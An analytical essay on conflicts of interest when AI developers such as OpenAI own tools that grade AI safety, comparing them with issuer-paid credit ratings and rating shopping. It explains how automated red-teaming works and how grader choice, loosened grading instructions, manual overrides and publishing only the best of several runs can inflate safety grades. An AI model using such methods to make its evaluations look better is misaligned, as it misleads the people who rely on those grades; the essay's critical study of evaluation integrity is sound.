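# Conflicts of interest when AI developers sell the tools that grade AI safety

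## Safety grades, credit ratings and conflicts of interest

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence test their systems before release. The testing produces a safety grade, which can be a score, a pass mark or a written conclusion about how the system behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Software now does much of this work. A grading tool sends the system hostile requests, uses an AI model to judge the answers, and adds up the results. Some companies that build AI models also own and sell these tools, so they may have a commercial interest in the grades their tools produce. Credit rating agencies have had a similar conflict of interest for half a century, because the sellers of the bonds they rate pay their fees. Economists have studied the consequences closely, especially since highly rated mortgage securities collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

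### A safety test from start to finish

A bank might want an AI agent to answer its customers' questions. The bank is a deployer because it builds its product on a model from a developer, a company that builds and sells AI models. The agent can look up balances and explain the bank's products, but it must not show one customer's account to another or tell anyone which fund to buy. Before launch, the bank's staff red-team the agent, which means they attack it themselves to see what breaks. They might use Promptfoo, an open-source grading tool now owned by OpenAI, which is also a developer.

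NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes three AI systems used in automated red teaming: the target (here the bank's agent), the adversarial model that writes the attacks, and the grader that reads each answer and decides whether the attack worked.

The staff begin by describing in ordinary prose the agent's job, the records it can access and the requests it should refuse. The tool uses this description both to write the attacks and to grade the answers. If the staff forget to mention that balances are private, the tool may have no basis for failing an answer that reveals a balance.

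Next they choose which types of test to run from the tool's list, such as leaks of personal data or unauthorised access to accounts. Promptfoo also lists tests made for finance, which check whether an agent invents market data or agrees with a customer's risky investment plan. The bank will find less public material to compare these with than it might expect. *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a test set for financial misuse, describes safety in finance as far less explored than capability. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the tool writes five tests per type unless the user asks for more. Five tests can easily miss a fault. An agent that fails one time in ten on some type of request has a 59% chance of passing all five, if the tests are independent, and a 12% chance of passing twenty.

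The adversarial model now writes the requests. The tool delivers some of them plainly and wraps others in a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to break its rules. The bank chooses which kinds of jailbreak to use and which model writes the attacks, and both choices affect how hard the test is. Promptfoo says its remote service writes significantly better attacks than a model running on the user's machines, so a bank that keeps everything in-house for privacy may get an easier test. Repeating an attack also makes the test harder. If an attack has a 2% chance of working on each try and the tool counts any success as a breach, fifty tries raise the chance of a breach to about 64%.

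Promptfoo's *About the Grader* lists OpenAI's gpt-5 as the default grader model, though the user can substitute another. The bank can also write its own grading guidance, which overrides the tool's standard criteria wherever the two conflict. One example in the documentation would be sensible for a bank. Under it, facts about a fund, such as its fees, should pass, and only a recommendation to buy or sell should fail. But the bank could just as easily enter a looser instruction that allows the agent to call a fund "a popular choice for people your age".

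How much can the choice of grader move the result? Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, held the answers fixed and changed only the grader. They ran eight automated graders over 1,040 answers to harmful requests, half from each of two older open models. On the 520 answers from Meta's Llama-3, one grader counted 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another counted 7.7%. A human reader counted 5.0%. All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, which sounds reassuring until one looks at the remaining 112. Those contained 39 of the 48 answers that the human reader judged harmful, so the graders split on about four in five of the harmful answers. (The human labels came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.)

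Some graders return a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to pick a cutoff. Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same set of scores from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

The bank also sets a pass threshold for the whole run. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* includes a sample script that blocks a release if fewer than 95% of tests pass, and the user can change that figure. The script gives every failure the same weight. In a run of 200 tests, a release with ten leaked balances would score 95% and pass, as would one with ten rude replies. The script excludes tests that ended in a technical error from the calculation.

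The last step is the report. Staff can read the grader's reasons and change a fail to a pass or a pass to a fail, which is necessary because graders make mistakes. They also choose which legal and industry frameworks the report covers and who gets to read it. Someone who sees only "96% passed" can't see any of these decisions. Even an honest 96% has limits. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the manual for another testing kit, describes a pass as "evidence, not a guarantee", since an AI judge has scored a finite set of cases.

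Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the procedure in exact terms. Let J be the grader, so that J(R, P) is 1 if it counts answer R to request P as a successful attack, and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate over n attacks is then the average

ASR = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)],

and the pass rate is 1 − ASR. Behind J stands a second function, s, the verdict that an ideal expert would give under a precise definition of harm. Anyone who relies on a safety grade cares about s, but the tool can only report J. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates support a comparison when they estimate comparable things (similar requests, similar conditions, the same idea of success) and when each measures its own target accurately. Two banks that each report 96% may meet neither condition.

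The bank made most of the choices in this example, and the toolmaker made the rest by writing the standard criteria and setting the defaults. Almost any of these choices can change the grade, even when made in good faith. Professionals have not yet settled on which choices are right. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

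### Bond ratings and who pays for them

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer, usually a company or a government, promises to repay it with interest. Few buyers can study every issuer's accounts to judge how likely repayment is, so they turn to credit rating agencies, which publish their assessments as letter grades. The *Updated Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, defines a rating as an estimate of relative credit risk, so an AAA rating places a bond among the safest, above one rated BBB, but does not guarantee any particular rate of default. The upper part of the scale is called "investment grade".

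S&P Global's *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) lists the users of ratings as investors, intermediaries, issuers, and businesses and financial institutions. Regulators also use ratings and have written them into their rules. According to Smith and Wright's *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, control roughly 85% of the market.

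John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and for decades the rating agencies earned most of their revenue by selling reports to investors. In October 1970, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Moody's would charge companies for rating their bonds, and S&P made the same change for corporate bonds in July 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the seller of a bond pays for its rating and chooses who rates it. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the nearly four-year gap between the two changes to measure how issuer-pays affected ratings.

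Historians and economists have not settled why the agencies switched to charging issuers. The most familiar explanation is the photocopier. Once copying became cheap, one subscriber could buy a ratings manual and pass copies to everyone else, which threatened the agencies' sales. Another explanation is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railway in 1970, which ended a long period in which few large American companies had defaulted. Investors grew nervous, and issuers became willing to pay for a reassuring grade. This cannot be the full explanation, because nervous investors should also have been willing to pay more for ratings.

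A third explanation is that bond markets had become larger and more complicated, and subscriptions may not have covered the cost of the analysts needed. Smith and Wright cite the economic historian Richard Sylla, who found that the agencies went from a "handful" of analysts before the change to 800 at S&P and 560 at Moody's by 1995. But the hiring came after the new revenue, so it may have been a result of the switch rather than its cause. Sylla considers the usual suspicion of issuer-pays too cynical, given the value of the analysts' work. The remaining explanation is regulation. White (2010), in *Markets*, describes rules that steered banks towards highly rated bonds. Where such rules applied, an issuer without a rating lost buyers and had good reason to pay for one.

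The arrangement drew its heaviest criticism after mortgage securities failed. In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans together and sold the bundles in slices, or tranches, some of which would absorb losses before others. The agencies gave many tranches their top grade, AAA. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Mortgage defaults began to climb in 2006. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, as the Center for Public Integrity recounts, and thousands of further cuts followed, leaving banks with securities they could not sell. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

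Critics blamed the issuer-pays model. The agencies' defenders replied that the agencies, like a number of respected market observers, had expected house prices to hold up. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports both positions and notes that corporate bond ratings reportedly did not run into the same problems. Issuers paid for those ratings too, so the issuer-pays model cannot fully explain the problems. Part of the explanation may be how much the agencies stood to earn. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, with most of the increase coming from complex securities.

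### What a conflict of interest is

"Conflict of interest" has a narrow technical meaning that doesn't accuse anybody, though people often use the term as a polite accusation. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, writing about doctors and drug companies, defined it in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the duty that other people rely on, such as protecting a patient's welfare or grading accurately. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, such as money, promotion or a favour to a friend. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually distorts the judgment. The lawyer Marc Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, objects that the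 concept hardly needed explaining, since it had long had a clear meaning in law and public policy.

A credit rating agency owes investors an accurate grade but earns its fee from the issuer. A developer that owns a grading tool owes the tool's users an accurate result but also sells models that the tool may grade. Both have a conflict of interest by this definition, even if all their grades have been correct.

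Bias is a consistent lean in the results, and it can arise without a conflict of interest. One grader that Wan and colleagues tested, the HarmBench classifier, missed 16 of the 26 harmful answers that the human reader found among Llama-3's responses. Of those 16, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The classifier passes an answer unless it is an unambiguous example of what was requested, and that strict criterion is enough to produce the lean.

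Fraud requires knowledge and an intent to deceive. An employee of the bank commits fraud if they read an answer that reveals a stranger's balance, know that it is a failure, change the grade to a pass and send the report to a regulator. The same employee may also use the button that changes grades to correct a real mistake by the grader.

Incompetence is doing the job badly, whatever the motive. OpenAI's moderation filter, another of the eight graders, flagged 34 answers from Llama-3 that the human reader considered harmless. Nearly all of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The filter flagged them for a technical reason: it processes only the answer, and the refusals mentioned bombs. But the errors made a competitor's model look worse than it was, so a reader could reasonably suspect OpenAI of bias, which shows how little a grade reveals about the motives behind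 it.

This is also why rules on conflicts of interest are based on people's circumstances rather than their motives. Professionals often object that they should be judged by their work, not their finances. The National Academies reply that most people who depend on a professional judgment cannot check it, and that those who could may not manage to do so until after the damage is done. The professional may not be much help either, since people can be influenced without noticing. The objection has somewhat more force for AI testing than for medicine, because a second party can run the same tests on the same agent if the agent's owner grants access and the tool's maker discloses how the tool grades.

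Outsiders often have to accept a safety grade as given. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Independent auditors do not yet solve the problem. Krywko (2026) notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors face growing demands to act as a check on developers, although no standard exists for a rigorous audit. The practical question is therefore whether anyone can trust a grade when its maker gains from a pass. Bond ratings offer the longest record to test an answer against. The important difference is that a rating agency gives its opinion of somebody else's bond, while a developer with a grading tool may be grading its own model or a competitor's.

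## AI developers as owners and sellers of grading tools

Promptfoo, the tool in the bank example, began as a side project of Ian Webster, who led the language-model engineering team at the chat service Discord. He found that ordinary security scanners could not catch the ways an AI product goes wrong, such as promising a customer something it has no authority to give. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Webster wrote his own tool, then launched a company around it in 2024 with Michael D'Angelo. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company.

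By then, more than 350,000 programmers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Many were probably using the free version, since Promptfoo said in July 2025 that a little over 30 Fortune 500 firms were on its paid platform. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, cites a reported valuation of $86 million after the 2025 funding round.

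OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to build and run AI agents. Frontier's early customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm. A company could then build an agent on OpenAI's platform, run it on OpenAI's model and test it with OpenAI's tool. OpenAI also promised to keep developing the open-source version, and Webster and D'Angelo promised it would keep supporting models from many companies.

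OpenAI's announcement also said the reports would help organisations "meet growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations for AI". This claim matters more for conflicts of interest than the rest of the announcement, because a company would like the compliance reports it sends to auditors, regulators or other outsiders to look good, whereas an engineer who runs a test to find bugs has good reason to want them found.

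The sale seems to have closed within days. Promptfoo posted a notice dated 16 March 2026 that it had joined OpenAI, and it now describes itself as part of OpenAI on its code page. OpenAI's original announcement still describes the deal as subject to closing conditions. *"AI evaluation platform" now describes three different jobs*, a page from LayerLens, which sells a competing product, relied on that announcement and still listed the deal as pending in July.

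OpenAI already had a grading product, Evals. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) told customers that it would shut Evals down on 30 November and recommended Promptfoo instead. It warned customers who moved their tests that scores might not match, and advised them to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it. Promptfoo users' scores may also change without their asking, because OpenAI plans to switch off gpt-5, the default grader model, on 11 December 2026. If the bank tests the same agent in November and again in January, two different models may grade it.

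### Tools from other developers and cloud companies

Like OpenAI, Microsoft owns tools that grade AI safety. It sells access to AI models through its cloud service and offers safety tests for them in a product called Foundry. Its AI Red Teaming Agent automatically attacks a customer's system and scores the results, and in November 2025 Microsoft released a preview that extends it to AI agents (Microsoft, 2025). The safety graders run on models hosted by Microsoft, so the customer does not supply the grader model. Microsoft also states that it has not evaluated the models classed as other companies' products, including Anthropic's, and that customers should run their own safety tests whichever kind of model they buy. This advice is sensible, but it also directs customers towards Microsoft's testing service.

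Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is stricter about settings. Its service for grading agents launched with 13 built-in evaluators covering correctness, helpfulness and safety, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Customers can write their own evaluators but cannot change how the built-in ones work. AWS also hosts graders from two open-source libraries. In the managed version of these, the service chooses the grader model, according to AWS's *Third-party evaluators*. Fixed settings prevent a customer such as a bank from loosening a built-in evaluator's grading instructions, but they give that power to AWS, which has its own interests as the seller.

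Several developers give their tools away. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares sixteen tools as of 9 November, ten of them open source. Of the five with the most stars on GitHub, all but Giskard belong to companies that also build AI models: OpenAI's Promptfoo (about 27,000 stars), NVIDIA's garak (10,000), Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (7,400) and Microsoft's PyRIT (4,800). Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use, and the index covers only red teaming tools. Still, a deployer that searches for a popular free tool will most likely find one owned by an AI developer. Alternatives include Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from the university ETH Zurich.

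Larger companies have been buying independent sellers of grading tools. Zscaler, a security company, announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025. Anaconda announced a deal for Enkrypt AI in August 2026, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode in November 2026. LayerLens also lists ClickHouse's purchase of Langfuse and Cisco's purchase of Galileo. These buyers mainly sell security, data or programming software, so they have less at stake than AI developers in whether a particular model passes. But security companies may have an incentive to make test results look frightening, because they can sell more protection to worried customers.

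Some sellers of grading tools have a conflict of interest even though they don't own a leading model. AI developers buy training data from companies that hire experts to write example answers, and some of those companies also rank the finished models. Scale AI is the best-known example. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was publishing rankings that included their models. Scale keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions favor a client's model.

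Bansal and Maini tested whether this dual role could bias a ranking even if everyone behaved honestly. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts at two rival data companies, and had each write answers to the same 10,000 instructions. They then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, and had both copies answer 805 new requests. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy had answered better.

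GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 407 times to 396, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its answers 489 times to 314. The choice of judge therefore shifted the result by about 12 percentage points, enough to turn a near-tie into a clear win. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, though. Only Claude was biased if the two copies were equally good, but if the Claude-trained copy was better, GPT-4o was. Because AI models played the human experts, the result is also weak evidence of how large the effect would be at an actual data company. Bansal and Maini add that they did not see the effect in Scale's rankings at the time.

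### Who pays and who gets hurt

Developers are involved in grading AI through four arrangements with different incentives, though people often discuss them as a single problem. In self-grading, a developer tests its own model. With a hired evaluator, the developer pays an outside organisation to test it. With a supplier's tool, a deployer tests its own product using software owned by the company that supplies the product's underlying model. With a rival's tool, one developer's software grades another developer's model.

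| Arrangement | Who pays | Whose system gets the grade | Who relies on it | Whom a false pass harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | The developer | The developer's | The developer's managers, customers, governments | Customers and the public, and the developer if the fault comes out |
| Hired evaluator | The developer | The developer's | Customers, investors, governments | Customers and the public, and the evaluator's reputation |
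| Supplier's tool | The deployer, or the supplier if the tool is free | The deployer's product, including the supplier's model | The deployer's managers, its customers, regulators | The deployer's customers, and the deployer |
| Rival's tool | A deployer choosing a model, or the tool's owner | A competitor's | The deployer | The deployer and its customers |

GPT-Red, an AI attacker that OpenAI built to break into its own models, is an example of self-grading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI considered it too effective to release. Its main purpose is to find weaknesses that OpenAI can fix. A conflict of interest arises when a developer also uses results like these to assure outsiders that a model is safe.

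Only the hired evaluator is strictly issuer-pays, because the developer chooses and pays an outside firm, which then gives an opinion under its own name. Giving outsiders access does not by itself make an assessment issuer-pays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four organisations assess its systems from the inside in November 2026. Whether that arrangement is issuer-pays depends on who funds those organisations.

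The bank using Promptfoo also arranges a grade for something it sells, but it is the evaluator. It runs the test and writes the report, and OpenAI does not sign anything. OpenAI may not receive a fee either, because the free version allows up to 10,000 test requests a month. The closest equivalent in the bond market would be a lender that gave its customers free rating software and let them grade the securities they made from its loans.

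Both sides of that deal may want the bank's agent to pass. The bank wants to launch it and show a regulator a clean report. OpenAI wants the bank to keep paying for its model, and a failure might send the bank to a competitor. Neither side is in the position of the investor who loses money when a rating is wrong.

The bank and OpenAI may also both want the truth. A leak of customers' balances would cost the bank far more than a delayed launch, and it would embarrass OpenAI. Whether the bank prefers an accurate tool or a lenient one probably depends on what the report is for. Its security staff run the test to find faults, so a tool that missed faults would be useless to them. A lenient tool becomes more attractive if the bank has already fixed its launch date and needs a report for its records. The same bank can have staff with each of these aims, and they may be using the same software.

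When a developer's tool grades a rival's model, the risk is that the grade will be too low rather than too high. OpenAI gains nothing from passing an Anthropic model that should fail, but it could gain from failing one that should pass. It has the opportunity, since Promptfoo advertises side-by-side comparisons of OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others, and OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows that its older product also graded competitors. Payment also works differently, because the person who wants the grade is a buyer choosing between models. That buyer is in a similar position to the investors who once subscribed to Moody's manuals, except that OpenAI also sells some of the models being compared, while Moody's did not sell bonds.

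A comparison can favour the tool's owner without anyone rigging it. Microsoft published one in which its red-teaming software attacked the same application running on three older models. The attack success rate was 0% against OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, 2% against a small Llama model, and 12.5% against a smaller model called Hermes. But Microsoft's cloud puts a content filter in front of the OpenAI model, and the other two ran without one. The post's author explained this, but someone who saw only the three percentages would attribute the filter's effect to the model.

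### Does the argument from rating agencies carry over?

People often explain their worry about developer-owned grading tools with an analogy to credit rating agencies: issuers paid the agencies, the ratings were too generous, and the same will happen with AI. The analogy leaves out most of the reasoning, which needs at least five premises.

1. Someone who wants a pass pays for the grade.
2. That person can take their business elsewhere after a fail.
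3. The grader has room to lean, because grading involves judgment.
4. The people who rely on the grade cannot easily check it.
5. A false pass mostly harms people who had no say in choosing the grader.

If all five conditions hold, grades can drift upwards without anyone lying. Slightly more generous graders win more customers, and the people who would object cannot see it happening. Laws that require a grade would add to the pressure, but this can happen without them.

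| Premise | Self-grading | Hired evaluator | Supplier's tool | Rival's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party that wants a pass pays | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| It can go elsewhere after a fail | Doesn't apply | Yes | Yes, at little cost | Yes |
| The grader has room to lean | Yes | Yes | Yes, and so does the deployer | Yes |
| Those who rely on the grade can't check it | Mostly | Mostly | True of outsiders, less so of the deployer | Less so |
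| A false pass mostly harms others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator who depends on steady work from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy with favourable assessments. They describe this as a risk but do not measure it, and there is little evidence that AI evaluators behave this way.

A developer that grades its own AI systems has a conflict of interest even though there is no outside grader who fears losing its business. A rating agency can at least refuse a client, but a developer's testing staff have only one client, which is also their employer. Readers can discount the developer's self-assessment, as investors would discount an AAA rating that a company gave its own bonds, provided that the report makes clear who did the testing.

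The supplier's tool is the hardest to classify. The bank can switch tools far more easily than a bond issuer could switch agencies, because several good ones are free, and it can change the grader's instructions without switching at all. Much of the pressure that rating agencies faced from outside could therefore arise inside the bank, without OpenAI doing anything. OpenAI's influence comes earlier, when it decides which tests exist and sets the defaults.

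OpenAI also has more at stake than a rating agency did. The agencies earned fees for grading and did not own the mortgages. OpenAI earns much more from its models than from Promptfoo, so its main secondary interest is in selling the models being tested. Changing who pays for Promptfoo would not change that interest, though a similar reform might well help with a hired evaluator.

The arrangements can also overlap. An outside evaluator the bank hires might choose Promptfoo because it is free and familiar. The evaluator's report would then depend on a tool owned by the company that supplied the model. Someone checking only the evaluator's independence would miss this conflict.

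The analogy to rating inflation mostly does not hold when a developer's tool grades a rival's model. The buyer wants an accurate answer, and the rival can rerun the comparison and complain if it was unfair. The risk is real, but it is closer to that of misleading advertising.

### The case for developer-made tools

Developers know a great deal about how their models fail. They can watch attacks as they happen and examine parts of a model that outsiders never see. Webster and D'Angelo said a main reason they sold to OpenAI was that they would have more resources there and could work on safety within the model and the systems that run it. GPT-Red suggests how much a developer can achieve with this access. It also suggests a limit, since OpenAI kept its strongest attacker for itself.

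Thurnherr and colleagues list expertise and low cost as the advantages of letting AI companies develop evaluations, and conflicts of interest and weaker oversight as the disadvantages. They recommend that government bodies develop tests of whether a model gives detailed help with advanced biological weapons, since these tests might need classified information. For tests of whether a model helps hackers, they recommend funding independent groups and possibly requiring developers to build some tests as well, if others can verify them.

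That condition is the most useful part of their framework. They ask whether a public body could detect that an evaluation did not work, and how long that would take, when a capable organisation's interests differ from the public's. Their memo is about tests that governments might rely on, but the same question applies to the bank. Suppose the bank plants a fake account with a balance of £4,817.22 and checks whether its agent ever reveals that number to the wrong customer. Anyone can search the answers for the number, so it hardly matters who wrote the software. But whether an agent has "agreed with" a customer's risky investment plan is a matter of judgment, so the grader's leanings, including any tendency to favour models from its own family, can change the grade.

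For many small deployers, the realistic alternative to a developer's tool is no test at all, not the careful independent assessment that critics tend to compare it with. A free tool that catches eight faults out of ten would leave these deployers much better off. This argument is strong when the deployer uses the results to fix its product, but weaker when the results go to a third party, who may give more weight to a false pass than to an honest admission that the product hasn't been tested.

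Open code is another safeguard against this conflict of interest. Promptfoo's licence lets anyone read the program, change it and distribute their own version. If OpenAI wrote a grading rule that favoured its own models, programmers at a rival such as Anthropic would have the skill and the motive to find it and publicise it.

Promptfoo is open source, but some of its tests depend on services outside the open code. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, several groups of tests work only through the company's own servers, including tests for harmful content, bias and medicine, and the bank's finance tests. The bank can read the attacks that come back, and Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* explains how to have a different model grade the answers. But the open licence doesn't cover the service that writes the attacks, so the bank can't easily tell whether it writes weaker attacks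 for some models than for others. Companies that buy the on-premises version can run everything themselves.

By default, Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns, writes the tests and grades the answers on its own servers. If the user supplies an OpenAI key, the work goes through their OpenAI account, and if they have signed in with ChatGPT, the tool can use that login. Users can choose Anthropic or a model on their own machine instead, but they have to know to do so. When Promptfoo's servers do the grading, they also receive the target's answers, even when the target is a model from one of OpenAI's competitors.

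Critics would find it harder to object to a tool with none of these limits. If a developer published every attack and grading rule, and the tool ran entirely on the user's machine with another company's grader model, the developer would lose most of the ways to bias a result in secret.

Opening the code would not remove all of the developer's influence. Code shows which tests a tool contains, but only an expert is likely to notice which ones are missing. A developer that knew of an embarrassing weakness in its own models could choose not to write a test for it, and might convince itself that other tests were more urgent. Open code also helps only if someone examines it. A competitor will look for rules that make its own models seem worse, but it has much less reason to look for rules that make every model seem safer, because it benefits from those too. Open code therefore protects rival developers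 better than it protects the bank's customers.

Open code also does not help a regulator who receives only the bank's report. A second party with the bank's settings, grading instructions and answers could repeat the grading cheaply, perhaps using Inspect or garak as well. That would be a far better check than most bond investors ever had. The bank can run Inspect and garak too, but their licences do not require it to report every result.

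## Rating shopping: choosing the most favourable grader

A bank that runs Promptfoo, Inspect and garak on the same agent will probably get three different results, and it can leave the two worse ones out of its report. Economists call this practice rating shopping. It biases published grades even when no grader inflates results to win business.

### The best of five honest tests

Suppose an AI system deserves a score of 70 and needs 75 to pass. No test measures it perfectly, because each one samples a limited number of requests and the grader misjudges some answers. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5. About two-thirds of scores will then fall between 65 and 75, and the average over many tests will be close to 70.

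One test passes the system 16% of the time, since a pass takes an error of more than one standard deviation in the system's favour. If the owner runs five tests and publishes the highest score, the system fails only when all five scores fall below 75. The chance of a pass is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58.

The average published score also rises to about 75.8, or 70 + (1.163 × 5), because the highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. A system that should fail now passes more often than not. An auditor who examined the published test would find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from leaving out the other four results.

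Running five tests is good practice if the owner uses all of them. The average of five scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so it would reach 75 only 1.3% of the time. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who test how AI affects users, recommends making several attempts and averaging the scores.

Independent errors are the best case for a shopper. Real graders often share errors, perhaps because they use the same grader model or learned from similar examples. Each error then has a part that all five tests share and a part peculiar to that test, and the owner can shop only over the second part. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average published score becomes

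70 + 1.163 × 5 × √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between errors | Chance that the best of five passes | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 75.8 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 74.1 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 71.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 70.0 |

A high correlation between tools' grades limits what an owner can gain from shopping, but it does not make the grades accurate. If five tools all miss the same fault, their grades will agree, and the owner will not need to look for a tool that misses it.

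### Complexity and secrecy

In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why ratings collapsed when they did. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. If shopping inflated the ratings, it was unclear why the problem took thirty years to show up.

They answer that assets became harder to value. They assume that each agency gives an unbiased forecast and that the issuer can choose which to publish. Forecasts for a simple bond are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by choosing. Forecasts for a complicated security differ more, which widens the gap between the best forecast and the average one. In the example above, the gain is 1.2 points when the standard deviation is 1, 5.8 when it is 5, and 11.6 when it is 10.

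Their argument assumes that investors take the published rating at face value, which is a strong assumption about professional bond buyers. In *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) drop this assumption and find that shopping persists even when investors fully understand what issuers are doing, provided that issuers can hide how many ratings they sought.

Some invented numbers illustrate their model. A project costs 100 to build. Good projects are worth 120, bad ones are worth 60, and half of all projects are good, so the average project is worth 90 and isn't worth building without more information. The issuer knows no more than the investors. Two agencies each sell an honest rating, high or low, that is correct 80% of the time. One high rating raises the project's expected value to 108 and two raise it to about 116, while a high and a low cancel out and leave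 it at 90.

An issuer cannot profit from hiding a rating if investors can see which agencies it approached. They will assume that an unpublished rating is low, because the issuer would have published a high one. Economists call this reasoning unravelling.

Now suppose the issuer's contacts with the agencies are secret. An issuer with one high rating can sell the project for 108 if investors take that rating at face value. It can also pay for a second rating, which has a 68% chance of being high. If it is high, the issuer publishes both and sells for 116. If it is low, the issuer hides it and still sells for 108. The second rating is therefore worth about 5.8 to the issuer (0.68 times the 8.5 increase in price), so the issuer has reason to buy it for any fee below that.

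If half of the issuers with a high first rating seek a second, 24% of those who publish a single high rating are hiding a low one. Investors can work this out, so they will pay about 103.6 for a project with one high rating, not 108. That price is right on average, so investors as a group do not overpay. But an issuer that sought only one rating gets 103.6 for a project worth 108, and an issuer hiding a low rating still profits from building a project that costs 100 and is worth 90.

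The second agency has little reason to object because it sells more ratings when issuers shop. Sangiorgi and Spatt conclude that issuers should have to disclose every preliminary rating they receive.

### What the bond evidence supports

Issuers seldom publish the ratings they turned down, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz used the number of published ratings, because a security with only one may have received a worse one that the issuer didn't publish.

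Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 30,499 tranches, most of them backed by home loans, that banks had repackaged into 534 larger deals between 2005 and 2007. They compared each tranche's first rating with its rating in January 2008. Agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. These results seem to contradict the theory of rating shopping, but the three groups contained different kinds of security. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest, for example, that complex securities may have needed at least two ratings because they were hard to assess.

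The pattern reversed when the researchers compared tranches of the same type and year. Tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among 4,654 tranches that began as AAA, having one rating instead of two added 13.8 points to the risk, although another version of the calculation gave 7.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The reversal deserves some caution because it depends on whether the controls capture why some securities had more ratings.

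S&P used to rate bundles of corporate debt on the assumption that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made the bundles look safer. In December 2005, after updating its criteria, it placed tranches from 18 deals under review. S&P alone had rated 14 of those deals. Mark Adelson, a researcher at the bank Nomura, thought the issuers had probably shopped for their ratings. They could have done so without luck or repeated attempts, because others in the market had already noticed that S&P's assumption was generous.

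A grader can also lose business by raising its standards. Sangiorgi and Spatt cite a 2007 press report that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

Shopping for a single rating cannot explain most of the collapse, however. Only 238 of the 4,938 downgraded tranches in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data had a single rating. Some issuers may have approached three agencies and dropped the lowest rating, which would leave two ratings and no sign of shopping. But S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated, so issuers had limited room to choose between them. Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Such a shared error would have misled even an investor who saw every rating.

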